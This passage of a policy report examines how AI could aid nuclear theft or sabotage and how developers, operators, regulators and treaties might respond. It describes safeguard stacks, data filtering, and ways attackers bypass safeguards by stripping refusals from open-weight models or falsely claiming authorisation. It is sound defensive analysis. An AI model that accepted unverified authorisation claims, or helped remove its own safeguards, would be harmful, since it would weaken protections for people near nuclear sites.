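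Anthropic seems to have moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had capability thresholds for all CBRN weapons, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still discussed all four types under one heading. By May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the weapons evaluations as chemical and biological. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, has long sections on chemical and biological tests but no heading for nuclear or radiological ones. This does not prove that the company has stopped working on nuclear and radiological risks, since the classifier may still be running and the NNSA's results were never public.

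Anthropic's current thresholds would not suit nuclear weapons well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the lower of the two covers helping someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one covers replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic describes as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. For nuclear weapons, the limiting factor is fissile material, so a threshold based on expertise would miss most of what makes an attack possible.

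Nuclear material is hard to get, which is a good reason to give nuclear weapons less attention than biological ones, but not to ignore radiological attacks or theft. Anthropic's card gives attacks on critical public infrastructure as an example of the hacking its cyber safeguards should block, and this presumably includes a cyberattack on a nuclear plant. But robbing a nuclear store is not a cyberattack, or an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. A model may well refuse to help with the robbery because it is an obvious crime, but no capability threshold requires the developer to measure how much the model could help.

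The law may keep nuclear risk among the risks that developers track. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both name radiological and nuclear risks alongside chemical and biological ones, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers both. Any comparison of the companies' own policies goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and version 3.4, the fourth revision since then, in July.

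### Removing knowledge before training

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Software scores each document for dangerous content, and the developer leaves out those with high scores. Anthropic's latest card mentions filtering only in general terms, among other methods for cleaning data.

Experiments suggest that filtering can work, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did about as well on other tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. Anthropic tested filtering for CBRN weapons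 in general, also in 2025, and found that it removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, with little effect on useful abilities.

Nuclear knowledge could be easier or harder to filter from training data. Much of the most dangerous information is already secret, so it should not be in public training data. But the public science behind reactors, medical isotopes and radiation protection overlaps with the science behind weapons, and a model without it would be of little use to a nuclear engineer. A private developer also can't always tell which public documents are sensitive. The government could supply a list, but the list would be very useful to anyone looking for those documents.

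Filtering has another weakness that matters more for theft and sabotage. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Target selection and planning depend on documents about particular sites, which an attacker can give to the model. Removing those documents from the training data would not stop the model from reading them later, and the ability to understand long technical documents is one of the main things customers pay for.

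### Refusals, filters and account checks

Most developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but newer models are not necessarily better at this. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions added on the company's own website improved the results. The tests covered harmful requests in general, and the summary gives no separate result for nuclear ones.

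Since people can sometimes bypass model safeguards, developers use several kinds at once. Anthropic's stricter deployment standard combined real-time classifiers that block dangerous answers with slower, more powerful ones that check afterwards for attempts to bypass the first set. Stricter blocking also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some of these because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. A nuclear classifier would involve the same trade-off, but there would be far fewer real attempts for it to stop.

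Account checks can reduce that inconvenience by giving trusted people wider access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions to vetted life scientists and plans to do the same for cybersecurity specialists. The card does not mention a similar programme for nuclear engineers. Such a programme could be fairly easy to set up because the industry is small and operators and regulators already know who works in it.

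Developers have to verify who users are outside the conversation, because anyone can tell a chatbot that they work for a regulator. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Verified accounts avoid relying on the model's judgement. They would not stop an insider, though, because a nuclear engineer with a grievance has a real name, a real employer and a legitimate reason to ask about reactors. Vetted access could even remove a filter that would otherwise have flagged that engineer's requests.

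Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and close the account if they find them. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Closing an account interrupts the work and may leave evidence for the police, but the user can try to open another account or go to another company. When someone is planning an attack, reviewing the whole account is probably more useful than reviewing single conversations, because each question may look like ordinary research on its own. But it also requires the developer to keep and examine much more of what users write, and most users have done nothing wrong.

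### The limits with open-weight models

Almost all of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that no company monitors. There is no account to close, and users can leave out the classifiers or train the copy further until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

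Filtering the training data is the main exception, because knowledge that a model never learned is also missing from the copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether further training could restore the knowledge they had removed. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from small models and from biology, and a determined group could use more data than they did. Filtering also does least to prevent the kind of help that nuclear security experts consider most worrying, because an open-weight model can still read whatever its user gives it.

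A developer can test for the worst case before it publishes a model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some CBRN material from the training data. It also trained copies of the models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. This is a better test than counting the finished model's refusals, since an attacker can remove them. OpenAI did not do the same for nuclear or radiological tasks. A private company would struggle to do so properly, because training a model to be good at weapons design would require data that the company cannot legally obtain.

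Khlaaf's argument is most reassuring for open-weight models. If nuclear secrets were never in the training data, they are not in the published parameters, and altering the model won't reveal them. But the argument applies only to secrets. Open-weight models can still explain public science and read public documents, as other models can.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. AISI found that open-weight models were recently about five to ten months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If nuclear-related abilities spread at a similar speed, which nobody has measured, a perfect classifier on the best commercial model would delay a patient attacker by less than a year. That could be enough time to fix a software flaw but not to rebuild a storage site, so nuclear operators also need to prepare for attackers whose AI model has no safeguards.

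## What can nuclear operators, regulators and treaties do?

An attacker with an open-weight model can ignore every filter that AI developers install, which leaves the nuclear site's own defences to stop the attack. This is one reason Case Lackner and Kara expect the work of countering AI-assisted attackers to fall disproportionately on the nuclear side. Some developers will also leave out adequate protections, through haste, ignorance or malice. Nuclear sites differ widely and much about them is secret, so developers can't design safeguards that block every misuse of a model against every site. Only an operator and its regulator can judge what a model would add to an attack on a particular plant, and they have to judge it again as models improve.

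### Who should carry the burden?

A calculation with invented figures shows the limits of relying on developers. Suppose that 60% of the attackers who want AI help use a commercial model, and that its safeguards block 80% of the help they ask for. The share of AI help that still gets through is:

1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52

Even perfect safeguards on commercial models would leave 40%. The real figure would be higher, because an attacker whose request was refused could switch to an open-weight model.

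There is still a good case for asking more of developers. A change to one widely used model protects every nuclear site, including those in countries with weak regulators, while a new barrier protects only one site. Developers also profit from each new model, while operators and regulators have to work out how it affects them. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting their commercially valuable models.

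Case Lackner and Kara give developers some of the work. They want safeguards that prevent a model from reconstructing non-public information, such as a facility's layout or the failures that would make it vulnerable. But their conclusion is about who will have to act, and they do not discuss who should pay. A government could leave site security to operators and still make developers fund part of the extra analysis, but it would have trouble collecting money from a foreign company that gives its model away.

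Case Lackner and Kara also recommend regular informal meetings between the two sides, where people could share sensitive information without being named as the source. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk, mostly about the command of nuclear weapons. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants found that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while developers don't understand nuclear operations. Informal meetings would help with both problems, but a developer could still withhold information about an unreleased model. A government institute that tests models before release could pass its findings to the nuclear regulator without relying on the developer's goodwill.

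### What would operators do differently?

Case Lackner and Kara list five areas where countries could start. They give no costs, deadlines or order of priority, and leave most of the practical detail to each state.

The first measure is data security. Checking documents for secrets one at a time does not stop someone from working out a secret by combining several of them, so an operator would need to check each new document against everything already public, including records about other plants of the same design. It could run an AI model on its own computers to see what the combination reveals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) would also protect data that people may not think of as documents, such as readings from internet-connected devices and files stored in the cloud (*Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape*, 2026).

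A systems approach means analysing accidents, intruders and hackers together. Safety engineers often treat equipment failures as random. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance of losing both is one in a million, but that figure doesn't apply if an attacker can reach both pumps. Safety engineers, guards and computer specialists would have to study the same equipment together and ask what someone could disable on purpose. The difficulty is that their analysis would be one of the most sensitive documents on the site.

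Stronger cyber security is the most familiar measure. Operators would have to assume that attackers can find old flaws quickly, and so fix them sooner or isolate equipment they can't fix. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025), by Anita Nilsson, who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, recommends periodically checking control software for unauthorised changes. This would also catch some insiders. Plants that install AI tools have to protect those as well, and the IAEA has started a research project on how to do so, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

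Case Lackner and Kara want supply-chain measures that account for impostors who use AI to pose as trusted suppliers. An operator could confirm every changed delivery or bank detail through a contact it already had, and require suppliers to report intrusions promptly. It would also need to know which products contain the same software. Dragos and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expect industrial sites to move towards the same control products, which would let attackers reuse malware from one industry in another. A nuclear plant that buys standard equipment to save money may therefore become vulnerable to some of the malware used against the oil industry.

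The last area is social engineering (phishing, impersonation and online recruitment), which mostly calls for improvements to existing insider programmes. None of the five areas is specific to AI, and a well-run operator would have reasons to work on all of them anyway. They are therefore fairly safe investments if AI helps attackers less than experts fear, but an operator can also easily claim that its existing programme already covers them.

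### How would a regulator revise the design basis threat?

The design basis threat determines how much of this an operator has to do. Intelligence agencies, police and ministries contribute what they know about possible attackers. The state then decides which attackers the operator must be able to defeat and which to deal with itself. The operator checks its guards, barriers and computers against the new design basis threat, closes the gaps and tests the result in exercises.

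The regulator has to specify how AI changes the attackers, because just adding "attackers may use AI" to the description would do little to help a guard commander. The real assumptions are secret, but invented ones can illustrate the kind of change.

| What the description covers | Older assumption (invented) | Revised assumption (invented) | What the site would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the site | What a visitor could see, plus a few documents | Anything a model could infer from all public records | Give this information to the mock attackers in exercises |
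| Computer skills | Only states and criminal gangs have them | Any armed group may have some | Test guards and computer staff in the same exercise |
| Insider's knowledge | One person's own job | A working understanding of the rest of the plant | Stop counting ignorance as a layer of protection |
| Deception | Crude emails | Convincing voices and documents | Require identity checks that don't rely on recognition |
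| Numbers and weapons | A small armed group | No change | No change |

Updating nuclear security to account for AI would not necessarily mean adding guards, because AI gives attackers no extra people or weapons. The update would matter most at sites where protection relies on keeping information from attackers.

Keeping the description up to date is harder. Suppose a regulator and its operators take two years to revise it and install upgrades. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years (2^(24/4.7)) and about 200-fold in three. A concrete wall would not get weaker in that time, and longer hacking tasks do not translate directly into danger at a nuclear plant. But a description that was accurate about computer attacks when the regulator began work would be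 badly out of date by the time the upgrades were ready.

Regulators can move faster when they have to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered interim security measures at nuclear power plants on 25 February 2002, less than six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It later issued an order on the design basis threat, according to NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*. But the NRC was responding to an attack that everyone had seen, and AI may improve attackers' abilities gradually, with no single event that makes an emergency order politically easy.

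NTI wants states to analyse threats continuously, tell operators promptly about changes and monitor how they respond. It says the design basis threat should include capabilities that adversaries have already demonstrated in the country or nearby. It also wants IAEA guides to recommend a minimum level of protection for nuclear power plants and Category I material, which would cover plausible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. This minimum matters more for AI, because the public record contains no AI-assisted attack on a nuclear site. But almost any capability can seem plausible, so a regulator could require expensive defences against one that never appears.

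Agreeing on triggers in advance could limit both problems. For example, a regulator could decide that if a model completes a realistic industrial test against active defenders, operators must introduce a set of extra measures within three months. The measures would be prepared before anyone knew whether a model would complete the test. This would not work for measures that require construction, and it would depend on somebody running the right tests.

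The threat assessment could also become a target. Nilsson warns that false information, which AI makes easier to produce, could distort it. Revising the assessment faster would leave less time to check where reports came from.

States can make some security improvements without forecasting what AI can do. NTI recommends that they keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible and reduce the total, a subject that no edition of the IAEA's physical protection recommendations has addressed. More than 20 countries have pledged to minimise civilian use of highly enriched uranium, and two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated their stocks. Removing all such material from a site eliminates the risk of its theft there, whatever AI tools a thief has, and saves the country the cost of guarding it.

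### Why are American rules becoming looser?

The United States has more nuclear power reactors than any other country, and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is reducing many security requirements. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a rule to make security regulation more efficient, following an executive order by President Trump, according to its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The NRC says the rule would remove duplicative and outdated requirements while maintaining oversight. Its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a revised guide to cyber security at power reactors among the accompanying drafts.

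Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, is the proposal's most detailed critic. According to UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the proposal would let operators replace their armed response forces with local police and would no longer require them to prevent some attacks that severely damage a reactor. Lyman explains in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC would not count a meltdown as radiological sabotage if projected public radiation doses stayed within set limits.

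The NRC could defend this as a graded approach, since an attack that harms nobody outside the site is less serious than one that does. But that defence relies on the projected doses being right even when an intelligent attacker is trying to make the release worse. Although the proposal loosens some requirements, it would strengthen protection against theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some new reactors that is enriched to just below the level that counts as highly enriched, and Lyman welcomes this change.

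Lyman also objects to an April 2026 decision under which the NRC will stop running its own mock attacks by 2028 and instead observe exercises that the plants conduct themselves. He says the commission has cut resources for some routine physical and cyber inspections by more than half. If AI is changing what attackers can do, independent exercises are one of the few ways to find out whether the guards have kept up.

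In April the NRC also proposed easing the rules for the more dangerous radioactive sources used outside nuclear plants. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) presents the changes as reducing unnecessary burden while still taking the current threat into account. These categories rank radioactive sources and are separate from Category I nuclear material. Amazon and Nemesys found material AI uplift only in planning a radiological attack. That is a reason to be careful about relaxing the rules, though their study alone doesn't show that the current ones are too weak.

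### Should public records stay public?

If AI makes public records more useful to attackers, the obvious response is to publish less, as Britain's nuclear regulator did with the BWRX-300. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that states may need to discuss how to balance security and transparency, but do not say where the balance should lie.

Secrecy also protects operators and regulators from criticism, which can make security worse. By 1998 the NRC had run mock attacks at 57 of the 68 American nuclear plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47%, the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman recounts that the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and it did. Staff who disagreed told the press, and the publicity forced the NRC to bring the exercises back. Today about 5–10% of plants fail each year. Lyman is an advocate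 rather than a neutral historian, but in this case outsiders improved security because they learned about a failure.

The public also needs information about safety. People who live near a planned reactor can't challenge its flood defences unless they can see the analysis. An engineer outside the company may notice a mistake that everyone inside has missed. These benefits are spread over many years and many documents, so a security official deciding whether to release one document may easily overlook them.

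Publication is also difficult to undo. After 11 September 2001, the NRC took its entire website offline and later restored it without some of the documents, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already saved. An AI model may also have learned from a document before its removal. Secrecy is therefore most useful for information that nobody has published yet, such as the detailed layouts of new reactors. Old records lose some of their value to an attacker, however, as plants replace equipment.

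Delaying publication whenever there is doubt has an advantage, because an agency can publish a document later but can't recall it once it is out. But officials could abuse this rule to hide an embarrassing failure, since they can find some doubt about nearly any document. A reviewer outside the operator and the security department would make such abuse harder.

It would also help to separate information about how well security works from information about how to defeat it. NTI recommends publishing regulations, policies, security budgets and overall judgements of performance, as well as reviews of serious incidents with sensitive details removed. For example, if a plant failed an exercise, the regulator could wait until the plant had fixed the fault and then announce the failure without describing the fault. This would preserve most of the public pressure that restored the American exercises.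 Safety documents are harder to divide this way, because the engineering details that let an independent expert find a mistake may also interest an attacker.

### Which duties are legally binding?

States decide how to protect their own nuclear sites, but several international agreements limit that freedom. The numbers of parties given below come from Nilsson's April 2025 account.

| Agreement | Whom it binds | Main duties | Limits |
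|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 165 parties | Protect civil nuclear material in international transport, punish theft and cooperate to recover stolen material | Does not require protection at domestic sites |
| 2005 Amendment to that convention | 137 parties | Protect civil material and facilities at home, including against sabotage | Leaves out military material and separate radioactive sources |
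| International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism | Its parties | Make nuclear and radiological terrorism a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects | Has few details on how to protect a site |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and secure related materials | Sets no detailed standard of protection |

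The Amendment contains 12 principles, including defence in depth, a graded approach and protection based on the state's evaluation of the threat. States must apply them as far as is "reasonable and practicable", which gives governments considerable room to decide what they can afford. The nuclear terrorism convention also covers military material and radioactive sources, and requires states to make every effort to protect them, taking IAEA recommendations into account.

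None of these agreements mentions AI, and the physical protection convention and its Amendment contain no specific requirements for computer security. Nilsson argues that they apply to AI anyway, because a state that has to base protection on its evaluation of the threat must include AI if AI is part of it. She doubts that reopening the treaties would be worth the effort, because the technology would change during the negotiations.

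The Amendment's history supports her view. States began the process in 1999 and approved the text in 2005, but it did not enter into force until May 2016 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). If a new AI amendment begun in 2026 also took 17 years, it would enter into force in 2043. In April 2025, 28 parties to the original convention had still not ratified the existing Amendment. Ratification would oblige them to protect domestic sites, so persuading them to ratify would probably achieve more than adding a clause about AI.

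Because these agreements use general language, however, a government that ignores AI completely does not clearly break any of them. Nuclear security also has no equivalent of IAEA safeguards inspections, since the agency provides security services only when a state requests them. The criminal provisions are unlikely to make developers more careful either, because the nuclear terrorism convention covers people who act intentionally, such as an attacker who used a model, but not a company that failed to foresee the misuse.

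### Can the IAEA's advice keep up?

IAEA guidance covers much of the detail that the treaties leave out, but it is mostly voluntary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, asks for physical protection in line with IAEA recommendations, so a country that wants to import a reactor has a practical reason to follow them.

Nilsson found in April 2025 that neither the IAEA's safety standards nor its security guidance addressed AI directly. WNTI (2025), an industry body for nuclear transport, reported that by September 2025 the agency was revising its 2011 physical protection recommendations and three other top-level security documents. Case Lackner's 2025 paper for NTI includes AI among the reasons to update the recommendations.

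NTI's 2026 paper proposes wording that would require digital systems and sensitive data to be protected against manipulation. The wording would address computer security throughout the text instead of in a separate chapter, which NTI worries would make it look optional. The paper also proposes that a unit independent of the one running the security system should manage performance tests. This could be a higher standard than the arrangement the NRC has chosen for American exercises, depending on how independent each plant's testers are.

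NTI discusses AI in its explanation of the threat, but its proposed paragraphs refer more generally to "new and emerging technologies". That phrase will not go out of date, but a state could buy drone-detection equipment and claim that it had followed the advice without considering AI. NTI suggests putting technical detail in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster, so the agency could name AI there. Nilsson recommends that international review teams examine how sites manage AI.

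The IAEA reviews countries' physical protection at their request. It has sent more than 100 review missions since 1996, but NTI reports that only a third of countries with nuclear materials or facilities requested one in the past five years. Adding a question about AI to the reviewers' checklist could help only the countries that request a review.

### The Asilomar principles and the 2026 treaty conference

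In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, governments and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in relation to nuclear and biological weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies organised the meeting. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out seven principles. The conference secretariat adopted them after the discussions, so they do not bind the participants, their employers or any government.

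The fourth and seventh principles are the most relevant to nuclear security. The fourth gives developers a special responsibility to anticipate nuclear and biological risks. They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these lower practical barriers to acquiring weapons, and support stronger oversight as risks increase. The seventh calls for active resilience against AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear and biological facilities, including attacks aimed at theft or sabotage. The fifth includes a useful warning for inspectors that a state could learn how to avoid detection if it obtained a copy of an AI system that detects secret weapons programmes.

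These principles put more responsibility on developers than Case Lackner and Kara do, but set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. A developer could endorse all seven without changing how it tests its next model. Herzog and colleagues want to follow them with a standing forum where developers and security experts would decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum would be more useful than the principles if developers agreed to share unreleased results there.

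Governments made less progress at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Herzog and colleagues report that negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft. According to InDepthNews, the language concerned AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. The removal is therefore weak evidence of governments' views on AI-assisted theft or sabotage.

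The language would not have become an agreed commitment even if it had been kept, because the conference ended without a consensus document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). It was the third review conference in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure largely to a dispute over wording about Iran. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, had suggested starting with less contentious technical subjects, such as how AI could support IAEA safeguards. States may find it easier to agree on that, but it would not directly protect a site from thieves.

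### Do AI laws cover nuclear misuse?

Unlike the Asilomar principles, laws on AI developers can be binding, and two of the main ones address nuclear risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include a model giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Help with stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a reactor does not clearly fit this description, because neither act necessarily involves creating a weapon.

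The California law also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, so it is poorly suited to cases where a model aggregates public information. A developer could argue that its model only summarised public records, and a court would have to decide whether the summary was substantially similar to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists CBRN risks, including the risk that a model helps someone acquire materials or design weapons, so it covers nuclear theft more clearly than the California law does. But under both systems, developers report to officials responsible for AI or emergencies and have no general duty to tell nuclear regulators what a new model can do. A regulator revising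 a design basis threat would have to get that information another way.
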